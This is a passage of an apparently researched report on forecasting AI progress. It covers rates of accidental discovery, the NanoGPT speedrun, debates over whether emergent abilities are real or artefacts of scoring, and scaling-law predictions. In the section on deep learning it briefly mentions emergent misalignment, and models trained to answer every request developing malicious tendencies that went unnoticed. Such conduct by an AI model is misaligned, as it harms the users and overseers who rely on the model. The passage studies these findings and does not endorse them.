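| Chinchilla correction | Yes | Apparently not | Yes, as an unused option | Abilities |
| Gains from random rewards | Tested on purpose | Apparently not | Probably, for the most part | Understanding |
| Subliminal learning | Tested on purpose | Partly, by the "evil numbers" result | No | Understanding |
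| AlexNet | Yes | In outline | No | Abilities |
| Residual networks | Yes | In outline | No | Abilities |
| Transformer | Yes | In outline | No | Abilities |

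## How often is progress accidental?

Three of the fourteen findings in the table were clear accidents, but the list favours famous and puzzling results, so it can't show how often discoveries are accidental. Estimating that rate requires choosing a set of discoveries before finding out how each was made. Researchers have done this for science as a whole, and their estimates range from about 6 to 55 percent.

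### Rates for science as a whole

One of the lower figures comes from scientists' own recollections. In a magazine feature called Citation Classics, scientists described how they had done their highly cited work. *Serendipity in the Sciences* (McCay-Peet and Wells, 2017) reports that Campanario's 1996 study of 205 of these commentaries found 17, or 8.3 percent, that mentioned chance or luck. Campanario counted both people who reached their goal by accident and people who found something unrelated to it, so a narrow definition doesn't explain the low figure. A likelier reason is that the scientists had to bring up the accident themselves.

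Scientists often leave accidents out of their papers. Only 5 of the original papers explained the lucky event or gave enough hints to reconstruct it. McCay-Peet and Wells describe the case of Lewis Thomas, who injected rabbits with a plant enzyme and saw their ears flop. This eventually led him to a discovery about rheumatic fever, but in his 1956 paper he wrote only that the reasons for the injections were "not relevant to the present discussion".

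Surveys give higher rates. Ross and colleagues cite a figure of 17 percent from a 2016 survey of more than 3,000 researchers, reported in *Tales of the Unexpected* (2022), an Elsevier working paper by Herbert, Plume and colleagues. *Management of Science, Serendipity, and Research Performance*, by Murayama, Nirei and Shimizu, uses another survey, in which about 55 percent of some 4,400 scientists in Japan and the United States said their main finding was serendipitous. Computer scientists had the highest rate of any field, at 61 percent.

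That 61 percent is the closest thing to a rate of accidental discovery in machine learning, but it probably reflects the wording of the question more than the role of chance in computer science. The survey asked whether the research had answered "questions not originally posed", so any project that changed direction halfway would qualify, even if chance played no part. The papers also date from 2001 to 2006, well before AlexNet, and only about a quarter of the scientists who received the survey replied.

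The measured rate of accidental drug discovery depends heavily on what people count. Ross and colleagues cite a rate as high as 33 percent from *Serendipity in anticancer drug discovery* (Hargrave-Thomas, Yu and Reynisson, 2012). The closest figure in that paper is 35.2 percent, which covers only cancer drugs. Of the 88 cancer drugs in use, 13 owed their discovery partly to an accident, and another 18 were chemical relatives of those 13. Without the relatives, the rate is 15 percent. For all 1,437 drugs on the market, the rate is 5.8 percent without relatives and 24.1 percent with them. Penicillin contributes 22 drugs to the higher figure.

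Including related cases measures how much of current practice can be traced back to an accident, rather than how often progress is accidental. By that standard, every language model that reasons in writing might count as partly accidental, because some of the people who discovered the technique were playing a text adventure game at the time.

Hargrave-Thomas and colleagues took their cases from an article and three books, including *Happy Accidents*, so their sample may overrepresent accidental discoveries. They think the true rate is higher than their estimate, because researchers don't report every accident. But stricter definitions give a lower rate. *Did Serendipity Contribute to the Discovery of New Antidepressant Drugs?* sorts discoveries by explicit criteria and concludes that purely serendipitous ones are relatively rare in pharmacology. Most begin with a chance observation, often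 in laboratory animals, and continue with deliberate trials. The discovery of emergent misalignment was similar, beginning with an unplanned question and continuing with a long series of planned experiments.

Comparing what researchers published with what they had proposed avoids relying on people's memories. Yaqub's team did this in *Unexpectedness in medical research* (2024), using machine learning to assign topics to more than 1.2 million papers funded by the US National Institutes of Health. About 70 percent of the papers had at least one topic missing from the grant. Huxley's *The Random World*, a magazine article about the study, reports that the share was 58 percent after the team excluded closely related topics, such as liver disease and liver cancer. But these figures measure departures from a plan, which researchers often make on purpose.

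Alexander Krauss's *Predictable serendipity* (2026), which covers more than 750 major discoveries, probably gives the most useful estimate. According to *Serendipity Revisited* (2026), a summary of the study, the sample includes all 533 discoveries that won Nobel prizes from 1901 to 2022, and others from textbooks and lists of great scientists. About one in six had a reported serendipitous moment. Krauss didn't choose the discoveries for their stories, which is a big advantage over the drug study. But famous discoveries attract anecdotes, and the count still includes only moments that somebody reported.

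All of these studies except the one on grants start from work that succeeded, so they miss accidents that led nowhere. Those failures aren't needed to work out what share of past progress began with an accident, but they are needed to work out how often an accident leads to a discovery, and hardly anyone records them. Another scientist, Aaron Kellner, also saw rabbits' ears flop after the same injection and didn't pursue it, and his missed chance is on record only because Thomas succeeded.

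### Do accidents follow new instruments?

Krauss argues that these accidents are less random than they look. According to *Predictable serendipity*, most of them happened when somebody first used a powerful new tool. An improved microscope revealed cells, for instance, and a more advanced spectrograph detected the first planet outside the solar system. The researchers weren't looking for what they found, but others with the same tool could have found it too. In *Engine of Discovery*, a book on the same research, Krauss calls many discoveries "almost inevitable" once the right tool exists.

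If this is right, accidental discoveries should cluster after new tools arrive, so a forecaster may have some idea of when people will stumble on something, but not of what it will be. Any one accident would also matter less. If Thomas had ignored the rabbits, somebody else would presumably have followed them up later.

Multiple discovery, in which separate groups find the same thing at about the same time, supports this view. The MIT Press Reader's *Is Discovery Inevitable or Serendipitous?* sets out the argument that such coincidences show a discovery was already "in the air". It also gives the reply that unknown scientists sometimes see further than the leading figures in their field, whose habits and established questions hold them back. But that reply is about who makes a discovery, and a discovery can be close to inevitable even if nobody could have guessed who would make it.

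Good Science Project's *Making Our Own Luck* reports that researchers examined 21 prize-winning breakthroughs and found a burst of papers on a new, fast-moving topic before each one. This suggests that breakthroughs have early signs, but it doesn't show how many similar bursts led to no breakthrough.

Krauss's argument has a similar weakness. Nobody could have seen cells without a microscope, but this shows only that the microscope was necessary. To show that a new tool makes surprises likely, one would have to list new tools, including the disappointing ones, and count the surprises that followed each. Working backwards from famous discoveries can't show this. Almost all modern science depends on some fairly recent tool, so it would also be hard to find a discovery that clearly contradicted the argument.

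Accidental discovery depends on people's habits as well as their tools. In the 1980s, North American university libraries adopted new cataloguing rules that moved some journals to different shelves, such as the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, which moved from A to J. Scientists looking for a familiar journal now walked past unfamiliar ones. Libraries made the change in different years, which created a natural experiment. *Serendipity in Science* (Nahm, Murciano-Goroff and colleagues, 2023) used it to study 2.4 million publications by about 520,000 researchers.

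After the move, researchers who were more open to unfamiliar ideas cited more unfamiliar and newer work, and their papers became more innovative than those of less open colleagues. Researchers with deep experience in one area tended to fall back on older work they already knew. Everyone at a given library had access to the same shelves, so access alone can't explain who benefited. This evidence is about reading rather than experiments, but it suggests that tools alone don't determine how often people make accidental discoveries.

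### Testing the argument on deep learning

In deep learning, the new instrument is usually a larger model or a longer training run. Chain of thought fits Krauss's argument well. Several users reported it soon after they got access to GPT-3, and other groups later rediscovered it. If the first users had missed it, others would probably have found it soon afterwards.

Emergent misalignment also fits this pattern. It barely appeared in weaker models, so researchers could hardly have found it much earlier, and the Stuttgart group nearly discovered it at the same time.

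Grokking is a worse fit. The training run was unusually long, but the network was tiny, and the effect also occurs in linear regression, a method far older than deep learning. Researchers could have found grokking years earlier if they had seen a reason to keep training a model that seemed to have stopped improving.

Researchers saw double descent long before anyone trained the large networks that made it famous. Szegedy found adversarial examples in a deep image network, but Goodfellow's explanation applies equally to a simple weighted sum of pixels, so researchers could have found them in a much older model.

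So the argument applies best to findings about what large language models can do, or will do after further training, and less well to findings about how learning works in general, where researchers had the equipment but no reason to look. They eventually had a reason to look for double descent, because large networks worked better than the textbooks implied they should.

Krauss's claim that others could have made the same discovery also depends on who has access to the model. Thousands of people could experiment with GPT-3 through a public service, but only people inside Anthropic could have noticed the malicious tendencies in the models it had trained to answer every request, and according to Owain Evans they didn't. Companies often use their strongest models internally before releasing them, or never release them, so some abilities may go unnoticed for longer because few people have the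 chance to stumble on them.

### The nearest count in machine learning

Nobody seems to have published a rate for machine learning comparable to Krauss's one in six. The closest evidence is METR's classification of improvements in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as fast as possible on eight graphics processors. The starting model is the smallest version of GPT-2, with 124 million parameters.

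Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors to the speedrun set 77 records and cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. A METR researcher, with help from the coding agent Claude Code, sorted the records by where the idea came from. Imported ideas came directly from a paper or software library, adapted ideas needed significant changes, and invented ideas originated in the speedrun. The researcher also rated how deep each idea was, from shallow changes such as adjusting a setting to breakthroughs that others adopted widely.

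METR reports a speedup of 6.7 times from imported ideas, 3.0 from adapted ones and 1.6 from invented ones. These numbers multiply. If one change makes training twice as fast and another makes it three times as fast, the two together make it six times as fast, not five. To divide up the total, one therefore has to use logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition:

share = ln(speedup from one group) / ln(total speedup)

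The 31-fold speedup amounts to about five halvings of the training time, and imported ideas account for 2.7 of them.

| Type of idea | Speedup | Halvings of training time | Share of the logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imported | 6.7× | 2.7 | 55% |
| Adapted | 3.0× | 1.6 | 32% |
| Invented | 1.6× | 0.7 | 14% |
| Shallow or moderate | 21× | 4.4 | 89% |
| Deep or breakthrough | 1.5× | 0.6 | 11% |

The first three rows divide up the same progress as the last two, and the shares don't add up exactly because of rounding. METR gives only a combined figure of roughly 21 for shallow and moderate ideas, and the last row is the remainder after subtracting that from 31.

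Most of the progress in this contest came from fairly ordinary changes, and more than half of it came from ideas others had already worked out. For example, one contributor got a 30 percent speedup mainly by switching to a newly released software library. This looks more like steady engineering than a series of lucky finds.

But where an idea came from doesn't show whether anyone found it by accident. An imported technique may have begun as a chance observation in another laboratory. If a contestant copied Noam Shazeer's unexplained improvements to the Transformer from his paper, they would count as imported, and so would a technique derived from theory. An invented idea may be the result of months of deliberate work. The best-known one is Muon, a method of updating a network's weights that companies have since used in much larger models. METR describes it as original research, not as a lucky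 find. To count accidents, METR would have had to ask the contributors what they were trying to do at the time.

The shares also depend on where the contest started. METR notes that early contributors were mostly catching up with published research, and only one of the first 20 records was an invention, compared with 33 percent of the later ones. In total, about 20 of the 77 records were inventions, so roughly a quarter of the records produced a seventh of the progress. Developers at the frontier have less published research left to adopt, so they presumably depend more on new ideas than the contestants did.

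Survivorship bias also affects this count. The public history contains only changes that set a record, and METR points out that people and AI agents may have tried many others that failed. The history would also leave out interesting observations that didn't make training faster, such as grokking.

### Do AI agents change the rate?

AI agents can now run experiments, and METR's history of the speedrun credits four of the records up to March 2026 partly to them. The researcher who wrote it rated all four as shallow or moderate, similar to recent human contributions. One of the agents, Station, also discovered that the compiled code had been silently ignoring a setting called window_size, a bug that people had missed for months.

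That discovery is better evidence that agents can notice things people overlook, the part of serendipity that Walpole called sagacity, than that progress is accidental. It involved an error, and nobody had asked for it specifically, but Station was looking for anything that would speed up training, and finding out that a setting does nothing is a normal part of that search. METR also doesn't know how closely people directed the agents or how many failed attempts came first.

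METR has also looked for signs that discovery in general is speeding up. Its *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) compared public records from several fields and found the sharpest rise in software vulnerabilities. OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, had 6 in all of 2025 and 39 by 5 August 2026. In mathematics, METR thinks an acceleration is likely but hard to measure. It counted three problems from well-known lists that people had solved with AI in 2026. Seven measures of algorithmic efficiency, including the NanoGPT speedrun, showed no clear acceleration, though companies may be keeping their best improvements secret.

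METR counts any advance in public knowledge as a discovery, so these figures don't show how many were accidental. Most probably weren't, because people tell agents what to look for, such as a vulnerability, a proof of a conjecture or a way to make a program faster. In one example METR quotes from Anthropic, a staff member who wasn't a mathematician asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. The staff member set the goal and left the choice of method to Claude.

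A simple formula separates the ways in which agents could affect the number of accidental discoveries:

accidental discoveries = N × a × f

Here N is the number of experiments, a is the chance that an experiment produces something valuable that nobody was looking for, and f is the chance that somebody notices it and follows it up. Agents raise N. If they run ten times as many experiments but f falls to a fifth of what it was, the number of accidental discoveries still doubles.

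Accidental discoveries could become a smaller share of all discoveries even as their number grows. Suppose a field makes 60 discoveries a year and 10 of them are accidental, which is Krauss's one in six. If agents multiply the other 50 by ten while accidental discoveries double, the field makes 520 a year, and 20 of them, or about 4 percent, are accidental. For a safety researcher worried about surprises, the number of accidental discoveries matters more than their share.

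It is hard to predict whether the accidental share of progress will rise or fall. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Cultivating Serendipity and Protecting Night Science* (2026), a guest post about research that proceeds without a clear hypothesis, warns that relying too much on AI tools could remove the frustrations that lead people to unexpected connections. Krenn and Champion (2026) argue that before AI can be an autonomous scientist, people will have to turn aims such as surprise and curiosity into objectives that a computer can pursue.

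Station's bug suggests that agents may already be good at noticing anomalies that affect their goal. Anomalies unrelated to the goal are a harder test. An agent told to save computing power would probably have stopped OpenAI's forgotten training run within hours.

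## Are sudden new abilities real, or a product of how they are measured?

An agent that stopped OpenAI's forgotten run would have been relying on the natural assumption that a score that has long been flat will stay flat. That assumption also seems to fail as language models get bigger. On some tasks, every small model does no better than guessing, and then a much larger one does well. If these jumps are real, a forecast based on small models can fail badly even if nobody makes an accidental discovery. But some researchers think many of the jumps come from how people score the answers.

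### Abilities that only larger models have

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) defined an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. They said nobody could therefore have predicted such an ability just by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores.

Three-digit addition is one example. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) gives the scores of three versions of GPT-3, and Wei and colleagues give the computation used to train each one.

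| Parameters | Training computation (operations) | Correct sums |
|---|---|---|
| 6.7 billion | 1.2 × 10²² | 1% |
| 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² | 8% |
| 175 billion | 31 × 10²² | 80% |

The score rises by 7 points in the first step and by 72 in the second, but the second step covers almost four doublings of computation and the first only about one. OpenAI trained no version in between, so these results can't show whether the score jumped at a particular size or climbed steadily.

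Another case is the Word in Context test, in which a model must judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Even the largest GPT-3 did no better than chance when given one example. Brown's team, which built GPT-3, suspected that its design or training objective was the cause. But Google's PaLM, which had the same general design and 540 billion parameters, later scored well above chance, so a larger model was enough.

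Wei and colleagues don't claim that an ability always requires a certain model size. On 14 tasks, a version of PaLM with 62 billion parameters beat chance, while GPT-3 and another Google model, LaMDA, did not, though each had more than twice as many parameters. The researchers think better training data may be part of the reason.

### How scoring can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, offered a different explanation. Suppose an answer is L tokens long, the model gets each token right with probability p, and the answer counts only if every token is right. If errors are independent, which is only roughly true, the chance of a correct answer is

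pᴸ

This is the same arithmetic as for a chain of reasoning steps. For a ten-token answer, it gives the following scores.

| Accuracy per token | Wrong tokens, on average | Fully correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 80% | 2 | 11% |
| 90% | 1 | 35% |
| 95% | 0.5 | 60% |

Suppose an answer counts only if all ten of its tokens are correct, and errors are independent. Raising the accuracy per token from 50 to 80 percent then adds only 11 points to the final score, while raising it from 80 to 95 percent, half as big a gain, adds 49. A small test can hide the early progress. At 50 percent accuracy per token, a model gets about 0.1 percent of answers right. It would need about 710 questions for an even chance of getting at least one right, so it will usually score zero on a test with 100 questions.

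The same formula removes the jump in GPT-3's addition scores. If each answer is treated as three separate digits, scores of 1, 8 and 80 percent correspond to about 22, 43 and 93 percent accuracy per digit. Each doubling of computation then adds less per-digit accuracy in the last step than in the first. This calculation is rough because some answers have four digits.

The length of the answer explains only part of why accuracy falls on longer sums. *A survey on GPT-3* (2022) reports that the largest version scored 80 percent on three-digit sums, 26 percent on four-digit sums and 9 percent on five-digit sums. If every digit were equally hard, the formula would give about 75 percent for four digits and 70 percent for five. The individual digits of a longer sum must also be harder to get right.

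Multiple-choice tests can create jumps even though the answer is a single letter. Suppose a model gives the right option a probability of 24 percent and the most likely wrong option 26 percent. If a slightly larger model reverses those numbers, the score on that question rises from zero to full marks. The total score jumps if many questions switch from wrong to right at about the same model size.

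Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation by having four models from the GPT-3 family, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. The share of fully correct answers jumped as model size increased. When the researchers rescored the same answers by token edit distance (the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to correct an answer), the improvement was smooth. With more test questions, they found that even the smallest model answered correctly more often than chance.

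They also found that over 92 percent of the emergent abilities people had identified in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, appeared under two scores, exact match and multiple choice. This is weak evidence unless we know what share of all BIG-Bench results use those scores. They tested the idea more directly by rescoring LaMDA's multiple-choice answers with a measure that depends on the model's probabilities, and the jumps disappeared.

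Finally, they created jumps on purpose. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted the photographs with an error below a chosen cut-off, the ability to reconstruct photographs seemed to appear suddenly.

Schaeffer told Stanford HAI, his university's institute for human-centred AI, that people could perhaps stop worrying about unpredictable abilities. He and his co-authors were more cautious in the paper, writing that some of the claimed abilities seemed to be mirages and that language models might still have others that really do emerge.

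### Jumps that survive a smoother score

One reply is that people often need the whole answer to be right. A sum with one wrong digit is wrong, and a program with one wrong character may not run. Even if a model's accuracy per token rises smoothly from 80 to 95 percent, a user who needs ten correct tokens in a row will find it far more useful. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the best way to score a model may depend on what people want.

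Wei and colleagues had already considered the scoring problem. They rescored three tasks that require written answers, using measures that give partial credit, such as BLEU, and still found jumps. But Schaeffer and colleagues point out that BLEU scores can also jump abruptly. BLEU usually counts matching runs of up to four words, so a perfect three-word answer can score zero.

Wei and colleagues also found that loss on six emergent tasks fell as models grew, even while ordinary scores stayed near chance. This supports the idea of hidden progress. On the three multiple-choice tasks, however, loss fell for wrong options as well as right ones, because larger models gave less extreme probabilities. The two losses diverged only at a certain model size, and scores rose substantially from there. Before that, the models seem to have been getting less overconfident without getting better at telling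 right options from wrong ones.

The same problem affects the Brier score, the measure that removed LaMDA's jumps. It adds up the squared differences between the model's probability for each option and the correct value, which is 1 for the right option and 0 for the others. Lower scores are better. Suppose a model puts 90 percent on one of four options at random and divides the rest equally. Its average Brier score is 1.31. A model that gives every option 25 percent scores 0.75. The score can therefore improve smoothly from 1.31 to 0.75 without the model getting any better at telling which option is right.

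In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They compared the models' pretraining loss with their scores on 12 sets of questions. On eight sets, scores rose steadily as the loss fell. On the other four, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to climb. Two of these four were sets of exam questions, including MMLU, which covers 57 subjects. The other two were GSM8K, a set of primary-school maths problems, and its Chinese translation.

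The threshold was at about the same loss for models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters. It remained when the team replaced exam accuracy with the probability of the right option, or with the Brier score, compared with a baseline of 0.75 for a guess split evenly across the options. The team reports only exact match for the maths problems, so the objection about scoring still applies there.

Du and colleagues therefore define an ability as emergent if it is absent in models with higher loss and present in models with lower loss. They connect this to model size with a scaling law. With a fixed amount of training text, the loss of a model with N parameters is roughly

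L(N) = E + (N₀ / N)^a

where E is the floor and N₀ and a are fitted constants. If an ability requires a loss below η, it appears when N reaches

N = N₀ / (η − E)^(1/a)

The size at which a model crosses the threshold depends on how much text it is trained on. This would help explain why an ability that once required a huge model can later appear in a smaller one.

The figure of 2.2 applies only to this team's text and tokens. Scores rose gradually once the models had passed the threshold, so "jump" overstates the change. Even so, a forecaster who had seen only the flat part of the curve would have missed the coming rise.

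### Runs that differ only by chance

Most graphs of scores against size use one model at each size. But training involves chance, because a network starts from random weights and is usually trained on its data in random order. A number called the random seed fixes those choices. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained many models that differed only in their seeds. On some tasks, the models split into two groups, those that had learned the task and those that hadn't.

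An average can hide this. Say that a successful run scores 95 percent and a failed run 5 percent. If a share q of the runs succeed, the average score is

95q + 5(1 − q)

Suppose q, the chance that a model succeeds, rises from 10 to 30, 50, 70 and 90 percent over five model sizes. The average score then rises smoothly from 14 to 32, 50, 68 and 86 percent, although each model scores either 5 or 95. Somebody who trains one model at each size might get 5, 5, 5, 95 and 95, and conclude that the ability appears at the fourth size. Somebody else who does the same might see it appear at the second. There is a 15 percent chance that the third-size model succeeds and the fourth-size model fails.

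Zhao and colleagues observed this pattern in small transformers that learned to add. They trained 200 models of each size on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. As the models grew, the most common score jumped at a certain size, while the average score and the share of successful runs mostly rose gradually. The first successful runs appeared abruptly, at three layers or at two attention heads per layer, well below the size at which most runs succeeded. This task does seem to have a real minimum model size, but a researcher who trained only one model of each size would probably overestimate it.

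To rule out a scoring artefact, they replaced exact match with the loss on the worst token in each answer, which changes smoothly with the model's probabilities, and still found the two groups.

Training a large language model 80 times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues imitated the process with Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. They replaced the weights in the final attention layer and the output layer with 80 different sets of random weights, then trained the models further on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. With 5 percent MMLU questions, most of the smaller models scored close to zero. With 10 percent, the smaller models split into a group near zero and a group at 25 percent or more, and their loss also showed the split. The larger models all scored around 25 percent or higher with the same mixture.

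Guessing among four options gives the right answer 25 percent of the time, so some of the successful models had learned little more than to answer in the required format, which the models near zero had not learned. This difference between runs is real, but it is less impressive than suddenly acquiring knowledge of law or history.

In a third experiment, small models learned to turn English statements such as "My unicorn does move" into questions. They could do this by moving the main auxiliary verb, as English grammar requires, or by following a simpler rule based on word order. Both rules fitted the training questions, but only the grammatical rule worked on the test sentences. With six layers, most of the 80 models scored 100 percent and some scored zero. With three layers, most scored around 70 percent, because they hadn't learned either rule consistently. Bigger models were more likely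 to settle on one rule, but it wasn't always the right one.

### Learning where to look

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for what changes inside a model when it acquires an ability. They studied five sizes of Pythia, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds for each. Pythia is a set of open language models whose developers published copies from many points in training.

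One task was to finish the second copy of a repeated string. Some of the smallest models never learned it, but all ten models at 160 million parameters did, as did all ten at 410 million. Larger models also learned it earlier on average, though the timing varied by seed. Within a run, the probability of the right token stayed very low and then jumped between consecutive checkpoints, usually 1,000 training steps apart. Because this probability is a continuous measure, an all-or-nothing score can't have caused the jump.

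The leap came as attention heads learned which earlier tokens to look at. For repetition, two of the heads formed a pair much like the one behind in-context learning. The researchers call these attention patterns sparse because only a few of the many positions matter. In a copy of a model saved just before the leap, they replaced the attention patterns of up to 16 heads with those from just after it. This recovered most of the improvement, which is strong evidence that those patterns were what the earlier model lacked.

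An artificial task helps explain why models can learn a pattern so abruptly. A small transformer saw 16 random bits and had to produce 16 more, each of which was 1 if an odd number of certain earlier bits were 1. If the answer depends on three bits, knowing two of them doesn't help, because the third is equally likely to change the answer or leave it alone. The model therefore gains almost nothing from a partly correct pattern. It also has many possible patterns to choose from, since there are 560 ways to choose 3 bits out of 16 and 12,870 ways to choose 8.

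With 8 bits, the model made almost no progress in 10,000 steps. When Baherwani and colleagues nudged its attention toward the right bits, it learned the task in under 1,000 steps. Unlike grokking, this kind of abrupt learning shows up in the training loss.

Even in the Pythia models, a benchmark could make these leaps look gradual, because different examples of the same task improved at different times and an average over hundreds of them would rise smoothly. For this reason, the researchers mostly followed one example per task. The models were small and the tasks simple, so it is uncertain how much of this applies to the abilities of today's largest models.

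*Understanding AI from the Inside* similarly concludes from the wider literature that the choice of score explains some reported jumps, but that researchers have also seen sharp changes in continuous measures, the loss on single examples and models' internal activity.

### Is "emergence" the right word?

Krakauer and colleagues object to calling something emergent just because it is sudden or surprising. In the study of complex systems, a property is emergent if it allows a new and simpler description of the whole system. For example, engineers can predict how water flows from its pressure and density without tracking every molecule. This simpler description doesn't depend on a sudden change.

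For a language model, they would want evidence that the network has formed a compact internal representation and uses it to do the task. They list five kinds of evidence, including reorganisation as the system grows, compression, and rules that carry over to new situations. A higher test score isn't enough, since a computer program may fail until somebody writes its last line and then work perfectly, and few people would call that emergence.

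By this standard, the evidence for a real new ability is stronger for the small network that learned to add on a clock than for GPT-3's leap in addition, because researchers found a simple method inside the small network. Baherwani and colleagues' attention patterns are partial evidence of the same kind. Most of the abilities on Wei and colleagues' list have no such evidence.

In *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, the philosopher Havlík (2025) argues instead that these abilities are genuinely emergent because they belong to the whole network, and nobody can work them out from its individual neurons. He also stresses how sensitive training is, citing an experiment in which changing a single starting weight by about one ten-billionth could affect the result as much as starting again with new random weights.

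The disagreement is partly about what "emergence" means. Krakauer and colleagues are right that we can infer little about what a network has learned from a jump in its score. But a forecaster who cares about what a model can do has to account for the jump whether or not people call it emergence.

### Sudden and unpredictable are different things

Jumps are most likely to be artefacts when long answers must be completely right, especially if the test is small and there are few model sizes to compare. GPT-3's addition fits this description well. The best evidence for real jumps comes from the small models whose runs split into two groups even when researchers measured loss, and from those that gained an ability when researchers changed the models' attention. MMLU falls in between. Its threshold still appears with smoother scores, but part of what models learn there may be how to answer multiple-choice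 questions.

A sudden jump in scores can be hard to predict even if it is an artefact of the metric. On a 100-token answer, a model that gets 98 percent of tokens right will get the whole answer right 13 percent of the time, and one that gets 99 percent right will do so 37 percent of the time. A forecaster would have to predict the accuracy per token very precisely to tell which to expect. Wei and colleagues could see the loss improving on their six tasks, but they couldn't tell from this at what model size the scores would rise.

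A real jump may be partly predictable. If the share of training runs that produce an ability rises gradually with model size, a forecaster could estimate the odds that the next model will have it. But a company that trains its largest model only once can't tell from those odds whether that model will have the ability.

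## Can a particular ability be predicted before a model has it?

While GPT-4 was still training, OpenAI used much smaller models to predict its final loss and how well it would write short programs. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), both forecasts were accurate. But GPT-4 did well on another task where larger models had been doing worse than smaller ones.

### What OpenAI could predict about GPT-4

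OpenAI forecast GPT-4's loss by fitting a scaling law that included a minimum achievable loss to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any results from that run. OpenAI measured the loss on code from its own codebase, which it had kept out of the training data.

To forecast programming ability, they used HumanEval, a set of problems that each ask for a short Python function. A model that attempts a problem many times solves it on some share of the attempts, which is its pass rate. The team found that, roughly,

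average of −ln(pass rate) = α / C^k

where C is the computing power used in training, and α and k are fitted constants. Suppose the left side is 3.0 for a small model, which means a typical pass rate of 5 percent, and that ten times more computing power cuts it by 30 percent. Three tenfold increases then bring it to 2.1, 1.47 and 1.03, or pass rates of 12, 23 and 36 percent.

OpenAI's team left out the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, and registered predictions of GPT-4's performance before its training ended. They based these predictions on models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. The prediction for the third-easiest group was very accurate, and most of the others were nearly as good, though GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

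The formula only works for pass rates above zero, because zero has no logarithm. The team therefore used only problems that every model used to fit the formula had solved at least once in a large number of attempts. They were predicting how fast occasional success would become reliable, which is easier than predicting when a model will first solve a problem that smaller models never solve.

Larger models had tended to do worse on a task called Hindsight Neglect, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. In this task, a model reads about a bet and decides whether taking it was right. Suppose somebody has a 90 percent chance of losing $100 and a 10 percent chance of winning $50, takes the bet and wins. The right answer is still no, because the bet loses $85 on average. *Agentic Large Language Models* explains that the prompt contains only examples in which good bets won and bad bets lost, so a model could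 wrongly conclude that the outcome determines the answer. Anyone extrapolating from smaller models would have predicted that GPT-4 would fail, and OpenAI presents the task as evidence that some capabilities remain hard to predict.

### From computing power to loss to score

Many forecasts of a single ability take two steps. The forecaster first fits a scaling law and uses it to predict the bigger model's loss. A second curve, fitted to models that already exist, then converts that loss into a score on the task. The second curve is often S-shaped:

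score = 1 / (1 + e^(s(L − m)))

Here L is the loss, m is the loss at which the score reaches one half, and s sets how steep the curve is.

Predicting benchmark scores from loss can work well. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) used the loss on each task's correct answers instead of general loss. It fitted separate curves for 17 tasks from a benchmark called CORE, then converted the average into a score for the whole benchmark. For a model left out of every fit, it predicted a score of 0.384, and the model scored 0.387.

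Errors enter the first step mainly because small models are easy to train badly. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and varied how many combinations of training settings were tried at each size. With 4 combinations, no scaling law was visible. With 64, one was visible but predicted larger models poorly, and it was accurate only with 256. Larger models are easier to tune: 28.1 percent of combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss at 134 million parameters, compared with 7.9 percent at 4 million. A forecaster who tunes too little will therefore underestimate how well small models can perform, as Kaplan's team did in 2020.

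The second step can magnify these errors. If s is 20, a model at the midpoint scores 50 percent, and a model whose loss is 0.05 lower scores 73 percent. An error of 0.05 in the loss can therefore become a 23-point error in the score.

The second step also adds errors. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) points out that it assumes the average loss is enough to predict every score and that the S-shaped curve is the right one. The first assumption is doubtful because the average covers many kinds of text. If a model got much better at predicting recipes but no better at predicting proofs, its average loss would still fall.

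The score on a multiple-choice test also depends on how much probability the model gives to each wrong option. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) identifies this as the reason such scores are hard to predict. A model can raise its probability for the right option from 20 to 30 percent and still get the question wrong if one of the wrong options rises to 35 percent.

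Even a perfect forecast of this kind describes a model only at the end of pretraining. Kaplan calls loss an excellent tool for forecasting a model's strength at that point, but *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that later training can change scores substantially even when pretraining compute stays the same.

### How often the second step works

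In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study of how task scores change with loss. Scores improved smoothly along the simple curve forecasters had hoped for on only 18 tasks (39 percent). On the others, scores fell as models improved, rose and then fell, varied erratically, showed no trend or jumped.

Small changes in an experiment could change the pattern. Scores on a test of common sense rose and fell in one group's experiments but followed a clean curve in another's, which differed in details such as the number of answer options. The researchers also compared models trained on two collections of web text, using a test of answering questions in conversation. Which collection looked better depended on whether they measured loss on web text or on computer code.

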